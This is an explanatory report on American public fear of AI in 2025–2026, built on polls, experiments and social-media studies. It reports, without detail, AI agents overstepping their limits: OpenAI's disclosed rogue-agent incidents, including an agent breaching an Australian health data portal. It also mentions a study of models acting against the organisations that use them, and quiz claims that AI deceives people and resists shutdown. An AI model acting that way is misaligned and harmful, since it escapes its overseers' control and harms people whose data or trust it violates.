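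OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages that shared a hashtag and dated from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting jumped when the model first disappeared and rose even higher around its final retirement. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights.

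Wu sorted the posts into eight themes, and none of them is fear of AI. This doesn't show that such fear is rare, because people who fear a chatbot are unlikely to post under a hashtag for saving it. The posts also came from only 6,270 accounts, which wrote about ten each. Belief in sentient AI was no higher in the 2026 AIMS wave than in 2024, so the campaign had no visible effect on national opinion.

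### AI agents that post about consciousness

In early 2026, AI agents were posting on Moltbook, a website resembling Reddit where they write the posts and comments while people mostly watch (*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, 2026). *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted 27,269 agents and 137,485 posts there in nine days. According to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), the most common theme was the agents' own consciousness and identity, accounting for about 31% of the posts analysed.

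*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) concludes that the story of emerging AI consciousness on Moltbook came mainly from humans, who spread it through the AI agents posting there. The study found that the material that made the agents seem conscious was concentrated in the posts that people had influenced most. It also describes onlookers who attributed consciousness to the agents and a cryptocurrency that rose 1,800% on the idea that they were sentient.

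The agents' posts were not especially threatening either. Zhang and colleagues found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment, and the agents that wrote most about consciousness interacted least with others. Anyone who panicked over a few hostile posts was therefore reacting to an unusual sample. These figures describe the agents' posts rather than the opinions of the people watching, so they do not measure how many people panicked.

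Moltbook also raises a problem for studies of ordinary websites. If AI agents also post on Reddit, and write about consciousness as often as they did on Moltbook, a topic model could show a surge in public interest that didn't happen. Rahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have written some of the posts they studied and that they couldn't reliably identify which ones.

### What posts add, and who is missing

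Posts have some advantages over surveys. They carry a date and time, so researchers can see a reaction build up and fade over days, while most polls on AI are months apart. Posts can also explain people's concerns in their own words, such as the loss of a friend or a broken programming tool, whereas a survey answer of "very concerned" gives no reason. They can also reveal groups that would barely show up in a national survey. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and a poll of 1,000 Americans might not include anyone from the campaign.

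Researchers can use old social media posts to study opinions that pollsters did not ask about at the time. Miyazaki and colleagues, for example, collected tweets written in 2019. Researchers could look for changes in this fear before the first AIMS survey in 2021 by searching old posts for words such as "sentient" and "take over" and reading a sample to separate fear from jokes.

Most people never post about AI, and those who do are unusual. Rahimzadeh and colleagues note that Reddit's AI communities attract technically minded people who adopt new products early. Someone who avoids chatbots out of fear has little reason to join r/ChatGPT, so the most frightened people may be the least likely to appear in the data. Miyazaki and colleagues studied only English tweets. Rahimzadeh and colleagues had to exclude about 181,000 of the 850,000 posts they first collected because the posts had been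 deleted or removed.

People who post often are counted many times unless researchers correct for it. Miyazaki and colleagues did so by averaging each person's tweets before averaging across people, but they could not correct for the absence of people who had written nothing. Weighting can't help much either, because researchers who study posts seldom know how old users are, where they live or how they vote. Koonchanok and colleagues tried to identify only users' occupations from their profiles, and failed for 40% of the tweets.

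## What news, warnings and debate do to the fear

Polls seldom prove that news coverage raised fear of AI, because a lot can happen between one poll and the next. Journalists still often attribute a rise in fear to whatever was in the news that month.

### How to link a change to an event

To show that an event changed opinion, a pollster needs one survey shortly before it and another shortly after, with the same questions and the same method of recruiting respondents. Earlier surveys also help, because they can show whether fear was already rising.

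A comparison group can help rule out other causes. If some people heard about the event and similar people did not, its effect is

(after − before, among those who heard) − (after − before, among those who did not).

A *difference in differences* compares the change in concern among people who heard a warning with the change among people who missed it. Suppose concern rises from 40% to 50% in the first group and from 40% to 46% in the second. The warning then explains 4 points of the 10-point rise, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed equally. That is doubtful when people choose their own news, because those who follow AI closely may react more strongly to every development.

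Random assignment removes this doubt because chance alone determines who reads the warning. But the experiment measures the effect of a few pages that people are paid to read, which may differ from the effect of several weeks of headlines.

The evidence on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 falls well short of this standard. Perceived threat rose between the late 2021 and spring 2023 waves of the AIMS survey, which used the same questions. But the pause letter and Lemoine's claim about LaMDA also came between those waves, so the survey can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT. It also has no comparison group, because the whole country lived through all three events.

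In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI had barely changed by December 2022, six months after Lemoine's claim and a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. It then jumped by the following summer. Neither event had a visible immediate effect on this general measure. The share rose while people were getting used to chatbots and AI leaders were issuing warnings, and Pew's figures are not enough to separate those two influences.

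### Human-like language and explicit warnings

Critics have long objected to saying that AI "thinks" or "decides", because such language may lead people to overestimate it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this language changes readers' views of AI. Between January and May 2026, they recruited 900 US residents through Prolific and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

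Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles, and then answered more questions. The articles were about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest things to buy or watch). The researchers edited each set into two versions with the same content but different wording. For instance, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI.

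The table shows average agreement, on a five-point scale, with statements about people losing control of AI. The changes are as published.

| Text | Readers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
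| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Warnings about AI | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Every group seemed to become less worried, even the one that read warnings, probably because the statements changed. Before reading, participants judged mild statements, such as that people may come to rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that people may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. We can therefore learn little from the falls in worry alone, but all the groups answered the same questions, so differences between the falls can show an effect of what each group read.

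Agreement fell 0.12 points less with human-like wording than with plain wording among people who read about language models, but 0.06 points more among those who read about recommendation systems. The average effect was 0.03 points, which is close to zero.

A small difference could mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. To distinguish these possibilities, Hou and colleagues calculated *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

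BF₀₁ = *p*(data | no effect)/*p*(data | some effect)

Under "some effect", they assumed the true effect could go in either direction and would typically be within half a point. They treated ratios below 3 as inconclusive. For loss of control, the ratio was 7.1 across both technologies, which is moderate evidence that human-like wording makes no meaningful difference. For language models alone it was only 1.9, so the way people write about chatbots could still have a modest effect.

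The warnings changed readers' views of AI. Their average rating of its impact on society fell by 0.40 points, while the other four groups became slightly more positive. The warnings included a 2023 newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to speak about the dangers, and a 2025 report by Anthropic on how AI models could act against the organisations that use them. Resignations and misbehaving AI were also in the news in autumn 2026, so this experiment is the closest experimental test of how such news affects people.

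Hou and colleagues called the effect of the warnings on fear of losing control inconclusive, because scores fell by 0.14 points, which was not clearly different from zero. But the stronger statements lowered everyone's scores, so a better comparison is with people who read neutral articles about language models. Their scores fell by an average of 0.35 points. The difference is 0.21 points, with a standard error of about 0.09 based on a rough calculation from the published *p*-values, so the warnings probably made people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been.

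None of the questions were about sentience. Participants answered right after reading, so the study can't show whether the effect of the warnings lasted a week, or whether years of reading about machines that "want" things would change how people see them.

Another objection to warnings about extinction is that they may distract people from harms AI already causes. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw randomly assigned news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. This fits the finding that people who worry more about one danger of AI tend to worry more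 about others.

### An evening at Harvard

A live debate might persuade people more than a few pages of text. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University about the book's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments raised by Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience.

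*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience before and after the event. Attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

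The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The results depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
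| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, as one would expect if they were hearing the arguments for the first time. They had started out at least as worried as the others, so they were not just catching up. There were too few experts to interpret their results, since the 20% who lowered their estimates were two people.

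The survey had no comparison group, but that matters less here than it does for measuring ChatGPT's effect, because little else could have changed the audience's minds in about an hour. It is less clear that the reported change was real, because people who have just heard an author argue that AI will kill everyone may guess which answer the organisers hope for and give it, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered only the first time. If unconvinced listeners were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the results from the 89 people who answered both times overstate the effect. Soares and Kestin were also studying the effect of their own event.

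The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. People who choose to spend an evening on this subject may be unusually open to the argument. The survey is evidence that a debate can raise fear among such people, at least for an evening, but it can't show how the same debate would affect people who wouldn't attend.

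### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, warnings from inside AI companies became national news. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) lists the main events. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress, which the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed.

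President Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction, and on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

Reports of misbehaving AI agents came out more gradually. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal in June, but the government didn't find out until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Gradual news like this is harder to connect to opinion than a resignation, because there is no single date on either side of which to compare opinion.

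Several pollsters asked about AI that month, including CBS News, which published its poll on 18 September. A majority worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents also expressed hope for scientific advances and concern about jobs. Pessimism outweighed optimism overall, but Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. The poll doesn't show how much of the worry was new. CBS News had also polled on AI in May, when 78% said that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power (CBS News (2026)). That question was about the companies' motives, so it doesn't provide a baseline for worry about machines acting on their own.

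In a September CNN poll, nearly nine in ten Americans were more concerned than excited about AI eventually surpassing human intelligence (The Yeshiva World, 2026, *AI ANXIETY*). In AP-NORC's September survey, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

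| Date in 2026 | Event | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | |
| 9 September | Hubinger gives his estimate | |
| 11 September | Trump says he has no concerns about extinction | |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | |
| 13–15 September | Trump's "hoax" remark (14 September) | Politico interviews 2,064 adults |
| 15–16 September | | *Trump and AI* interviews 1,007 likely voters |
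| 18 September | | CBS News publishes its poll |
| 18–21 September | | YouGov interviews Americans about AI's risks and benefits |
| 30 September | | Quinnipiac publishes its poll |
| 8 October | | AP-NORC publishes its September survey |

Politico's interviews began five days after Coxon's resignation, which is ideal timing for gauging opinion after the event. Measuring a change would also require answers to the same question from before the resignation.

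### Comparisons that work and comparisons that don't

SmarterArticles concludes that the events of September "did move the numbers", citing the 63% in Politico's poll who saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The only earlier figure it gives for such a catastrophe is from an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, in which 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity. The difference in wording alone could account for the 10-point gap, and the polls were also 11 months apart.

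The same method can also produce the opposite conclusion, that the warnings calmed people down. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's September survey. The gap more likely arose because the two pollsters recruit respondents differently or worded the question differently. Their results also differed on how many people thought development was too slow, with 8% in AP-NORC's survey and 2% in YouGov's.

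YouGov's extinction question allows a better comparison because its wording stayed the same. But the spring and September readings were about five months apart, so any increase between them could have happened in May or July. After its poll of 18–21 September, YouGov described concerns about AI as "rising quickly", but that describes a trend rather than a change in one particular week.

Other measures had worsened before September. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, with the same question and method. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less positive after two years of improvement. If fear was already growing by, for example, one percentage point a month, that trend alone would explain a 5-point rise between spring and September.

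A panel that questions the same people repeatedly could detect a smaller change than two separate samples. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its core questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and 1,241 people answered both times. For a share *p* and a correlation *r* between people's first and second answers, the margin of error on the change is roughly

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)/*n*).

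If two surveys each question a different 1,241 people and opinion is evenly split, the margin of error on the change between them is 3.9 points. Questioning the same people twice reduces it to about 2.2 points, before accounting for weighting, if their answers correlate at *r* = 0.7. Both published waves predate the September warnings, so they provide a baseline. If the Center asked the same people the same questions in the autumn, it could show who had become more worried, although other events since July could also have contributed to their worry.

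Trump made his remark on the second of the three days of Politico's survey, so the pollster could study its effect by comparing people interviewed on 13 September with those interviewed on 15 September. If a third of the sample answered each day, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points before weighting, so only a large effect would be visible. People who answer on the first day may also differ from those who answer later, so the pollster would need to check that the two groups were alike in age, politics and other traits.

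Polls give little sign that Trump's voters as a whole shared his view. Landymore reports that 60% of them in Politico's poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. In *Trump and AI*, whose interviews began the day after the remark, 73% of Republicans said they prioritised safety in AI over innovation. That share might have been even higher without the remark.

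The remark also came too late to have created the new political divide over AI, because the parties had switched places on confidence in it before the September dispute began. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while among Republicans it rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence barely changed, though confidence in AI is different from fear of extinction.

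### Real danger or publicity

Fear may be rising because people are responding sensibly to events and to warnings from experts in the technology. Another explanation is that the fear comes from heavy media coverage and from companies that benefit when their products sound powerful.

The experiments give some support to the first explanation. Articles about specific dangers changed readers' views, while human-like language had little or no effect, so people seem to respond more to what a text claims than to its style. About half of Politico's respondents thought the AI leaders issuing warnings believed them, and only 26% dismissed the warnings as a marketing stunt. However, an exaggerated warning could be just as persuasive as an accurate one, so evidence that warnings can raise fear doesn't show whether the fear is justified.

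The evidence for the second explanation is weaker. Many Americans distrust AI companies, as the 78% in CBS News' May poll suggests, but that doesn't show what made people afraid. Publicity might frighten people who don't recognise it as publicity, and people who do recognise it might still be frightened by the reports of misbehaving agents. A warning can help a company by making its product sound impressive, but it can also harm the company by leading people to support a pause, as 48% did in Politico's poll.

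The two explanations are hard to separate because almost everyone learns about events through news coverage. An experiment could partly separate them by giving randomly chosen groups the same warning from different sources, such as a chief executive, a researcher who has resigned and a scientist with no ties to the industry. If all three versions were equally persuasive, the company's name and reputation would not explain the effect. To study the amount of coverage, researchers could vary how many such articles people read over several weeks and measure how long any effect lasts.

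Concern about extinction fell during 2024 even though AI kept improving, which is hard to explain if fear simply follows the technology. The coverage explanation would fit if news organisations ran fewer stories about extinction in 2024 and more in 2025. Researchers could check this by counting the stories each month and comparing the totals with YouGov's results. But there are only seven readings between April 2023 and spring 2026, so anything that dipped in 2024 and then recovered would seem to match.

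## How much the fear matters to those who report it

*Salience* is how much an issue occupies people compared with other issues. Someone can sincerely tell a pollster that AI will probably end humanity and then not think about it for months, so an issue can have low salience even when polls show widespread worry about it.

In The Argument's poll of registered voters around the start of June 2026, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, Jain reports. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue.

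Subtracting the 25% from the 27% leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and prioritised AI, or about 7% of those who expected extinction. The other 4% of voters who prioritised AI came from the 73% who didn't think extinction likely, and were about 5% of that group. Expecting AI to end humanity therefore made little difference to whether a voter considered AI a top issue. The comparison is rough because, with rounding, the 2% could be anything from 1% to 3%. Even so, about nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction put two other issues first.

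The poll doesn't fully support The Argument's headline claim that these voters "don't care", because it counts a voter whose third most important issue is AI the same as one who never thinks about AI.

### What AI competes with

When voters can name any issue, they seldom seem to name AI. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters in mid-June for the most important political issue "in just a few words". About a third said the economy. The pollster sorted the answers into 12 named categories. None was AI, although climate had its own category with only 1% of answers. Any answers that mentioned AI must be among the 6% in "other" or in a broader category such as the economy. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that far more voters wanted candidates for Congress to talk about economic issues than about anything else, and many specifically mentioned prices.

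Lists of issues are weaker evidence of how much people worry about AI if the pollster leaves AI out. In a Gallup survey from March 2026, Americans rated 16 domestic worries, but AI wasn't one of them. SmarterArticles treats its absence from the results as a sign that people don't worry about AI, though respondents had no way to say that they did.

Some voters may have AI in mind when they say "the economy". Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, and reports that 79% of the public worry that the government has no plan for the displacement of entire industries. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. This overlap could hide worry about AI and jobs, but it is unlikely to hide worry about extinction,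 which few people would call an economic issue.

### Why expecting extinction might not make AI a priority

Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. They note that voters in their poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares the situation to abortion in the United States, where polls gave little warning of how strongly voters would react once the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. If that comparison holds, the 6% could rise quickly after a serious accident. But voters who oppose factory automation may be thinking of wages, so the poll result on automation doesn't show what would make extinction a priority.

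There are at least four more specific explanations, and a pollster could test each of them.

People may have little confidence in their answer. Someone who has never considered the question may pick "likely" within seconds and soon forget it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, offers some support for this. The respondents who knew least about what AI can do were less likely than others to have thought about its long-term impact, yet 70% of them said they were concerned about it. A pollster could ask people how sure they are and repeat the question a month later. If many of the "likely" answers had changed, there would be little reason to expect them to influence anyone's vote.

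People who fear extinction from AI may also rank the issue low because they think the danger is far off. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that far fewer people expected extinction within 10 years than within 50, and a voter may reasonably deal with this year's rent first. Nearer harms also worry more people. In early 2026, YouGov found that 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, about twice the share concerned that a technology would end the human race. A pollster could test this explanation by asking when people expect extinction. If the explanation is right, those who say "within ten years" should rank AI higher than those who say "within a century".

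Feeling helpless may also keep worried people from calling AI a top issue. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 64% wanted nobody to build superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe, while 67% expected someone to build it. At least 31% must therefore have held both views, though some of them may expect the proof of safety to come first. Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, 30% trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with about 20% of all adults. Worried voters also had no obvious party to support. When Fox News asked in April 2026 which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. An experiment could test the effect of helplessness by describing a workable safety law to a random half of the sample. If helplessness matters, more people in that half should call AI a top issue.

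The last explanation is *expressive answering*, in which people answer a question to express an attitude rather than a belief. In September 2026, 74% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and some people who feel that way may call extinction likely because it is the harshest answer available. Researchers sometimes discourage expressive answers by paying for correct ones, but they could not pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. They could instead let a random half of respondents criticise AI companies before answering the extinction question. If fewer people in that half than in the other called extinction likely, some of the other half's answers were probably expressive. The test could fail, though, because criticising the companies might remind people of reasons to be afraid.

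### Finding chatbots helpful and expecting disaster

In the October survey by Yahoo/YouGov (2025), as reported by SmarterArticles, 53% of US adults thought AI was likely to destroy humanity and 63% thought it was likely to become too advanced for people to control. The survey's margin of error was 3.1 points. At least 10% of respondents therefore thought people were likely to lose control of AI but did not think it was likely to destroy humanity.

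In the same survey, 85% of people who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. That is a share of chatbot users, while the 53% is a share of all adults, so the two figures may describe largely different people, although SmarterArticles presents it as a puzzle that a population expecting machines to destroy it goes on using them. If 60% of adults had used a chatbot, for example, those who found them helpful would make up 51% of adults (0.85 × 60%), and as few as 4% of adults could be in both groups (51% + 53% − 100%).

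The real overlap is probably much larger, but the people in it may still be sincere. They may think today's chatbots are harmless and fear later systems. They may also realise that giving up a chatbot would inconvenience them every day and barely affect what AI companies do, just as someone who worries about climate change may still drive to work.

### More scared of AI than of a loved one's illness?

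Chapman University published its annual survey of Americans' fears in October 2026. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One* (Tangermann, 2026) concluded that people fear AI more than a terminal diagnosis in the family.

The survey questioned 1,221 adults in April, according to カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), a Japanese report that gives the full top ten. Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third, at 51.9%. Fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill ranked fourth, at 51.8%, a difference of about one respondent. The fear that AI will hurt the economy ranked seventh, below both the illness and the death of a loved one.

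The Chapman survey ranks each fear by the share of people who say they are "afraid" or "very afraid" of it. Respondents did not have to choose between fears, such as AI and a relative's illness. The ranking also counts both answers equally, so a voter who is somewhat uneasy about fake campaign videos but ticks "afraid" adds as much to that fear's total as a parent who is very afraid for a child adds to theirs. Neither AI item in the top ten mentions sentience, loss of control or extinction.

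The ranking can't show a rise in these fears either. Ayhan (2026), in *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, a Turkish account of the survey, says that researchers added separate questions about AI fears for the first time in 2026. AI's harm to politics therefore has no earlier rank. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) has the previous year's figures for everything else in the top ten:

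| Share "afraid" or "very afraid" | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% | 61.1% |
| US involvement in another world war | 55.3% | 58% |
| AI harming the political process | – | 51.9% |
| Loved one becoming seriously ill | 58.9% | 51.8% |
| Loved one dying | 55.3% | 50.6% |
| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2% | 50.6% |
| AI hurting the economy | – | 49.7% |
| Government tracking of personal data | 52.7% | 48.9% |
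| Biological warfare | 52.3% | 48.2% |
| Terrorist attack | 49.9% | 47.3% |

Of the eight fears with figures for both years, seven became less common. A score of 51.9% would have ranked 13th in 2025, so AI ranks third partly because other fears declined. The cause of the decline may be who answered or how they used the scale, since so many unrelated fears fell together and Americans seem unlikely to have started caring less about their families within a year.

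The only AI fear that Chapman asked about in earlier years is that AI will replace people in the workforce. The share of respondents reporting this fear was 46.8% in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) and 49.2% in 2025, when it ranked 17th. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) places it in the top 25 for 2026. It missed the top ten that year, so its share was at most 47.3%, the figure for the fear in tenth place. Fear of AI replacing workers therefore shows no increase since 2025 and may have declined.

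Tangermann also quotes Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, who warns that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story".

### Stop, slow down or never build it

Policy questions also test how seriously people take their fear, because respondents have to say what they want done about it. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for the pace of AI development in September 2026, 77% of respondents chose either slowing it down (47%) or stopping it until its safety can be evaluated (30%).

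In the same poll, 38% were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. At least 8% of Americans were very concerned about this but didn't choose to stop AI development, even if everyone who did choose to stop it was very concerned. They may think slowing down is enough, or that stopping would let China get ahead. Slightly more people wanted to stop or slow development (77%) than were concerned about survival at all (73%), so some of them must have had other reasons.

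The Future of Life Institute's survey, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025, found more opposition to superhuman AI than to "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled humans rather than far exceed them. Bryson Gillette reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 64% wanted either that or proof that it is safe and controllable first. The equivalent total for expert-level AI was 57%. Only 16% wanted development of superhuman AI to continue through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

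The Institute campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, so it has an interest in the result. Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". They also read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks. Most people have probably never heard that forecast, so the answers may differ from what Americans thought before reading the description.

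"Only once it is proven safe" is also easy to agree with, because rejecting it can sound like supporting unsafe AI. The question format matters too. When respondents rated several approaches separately, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Many must have supported both, although they are different policies. Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick one, which may be a large part of why only 30% chose to stop.

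Bryson Gillette also found that 72% of people with high scores on a quiz about AI's present abilities opposed building superhuman AI without proof of safety, compared with 49% of those with low scores. Knowledge may make people more cautious, but existing distrust of AI could also produce part of this gap. The quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent a shutdown, and people who think the worst of AI would get those questions right without knowing much about it.

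None of these answers required respondents to give anything up. Quinnipiac came closer to a trade-off when it asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", which 86% supported and 9% opposed. But people who don't expect to gain much from faster AI give up little by slowing it down. The same is true of banning sentient AI, which most respondents to the AIMS survey support. A harder question would include a personal sacrifice, such as waiting several more years for a new medical treatment.

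### What people do

Little of the public's concern has turned into protest. SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people marched past the London offices of AI companies on 28 February 2026, in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety. However, most people with strong opinions never march, and a London protest is weak evidence of how Americans feel.

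Americans have acted on AI in their own communities. Marketplace reports that opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, hardened across party lines during 2026. This fits Jain's view that people respond once AI affects their own lives. But residents can object to a data centre because of its water use or noise, so their campaigns don't measure fear of AI itself.

People who are wary of AI tend to use it less. In Chapman's 2026 survey, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared its effect on politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 30% of those who opposed developing expert-level AI without proof of safety had never used AI tools, while 40% of those happy with development under current conditions used them daily.

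Political groups show a similar pattern. In March 2026, according to YouGov (2026), 71% of very liberal Americans had tried AI but only 18% used it regularly, so 53% had tried it without becoming regular users. Among the very conservative, 61% had tried it and 28% used it regularly, leaving 33% who had tried it without becoming regular users. By that September, liberals were also more worried about extinction than conservatives.

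These comparisons can't show that fear made anyone give up AI. カラパイア reports that Chapman's researchers don't know whether using AI reduces fear or less fearful people are more willing to use it. Age may also be a factor, since opponents of advanced AI in Bryson Gillette's survey were older than average. Fear of extinction may not follow the same pattern, because frequent users were the more worried group in YouGov's April 2023 poll. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to see whether those who became more afraid later used AI less.

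Donations would be a more direct test, because money given to one cause can't go to another. Researchers could give every respondent $10 to keep or divide among several charities, including one that works on AI safety. If people who think extinction is likely gave that charity no more than other people did, their belief would affect their spending as little as it affected their choice of top issues in The Argument's poll.
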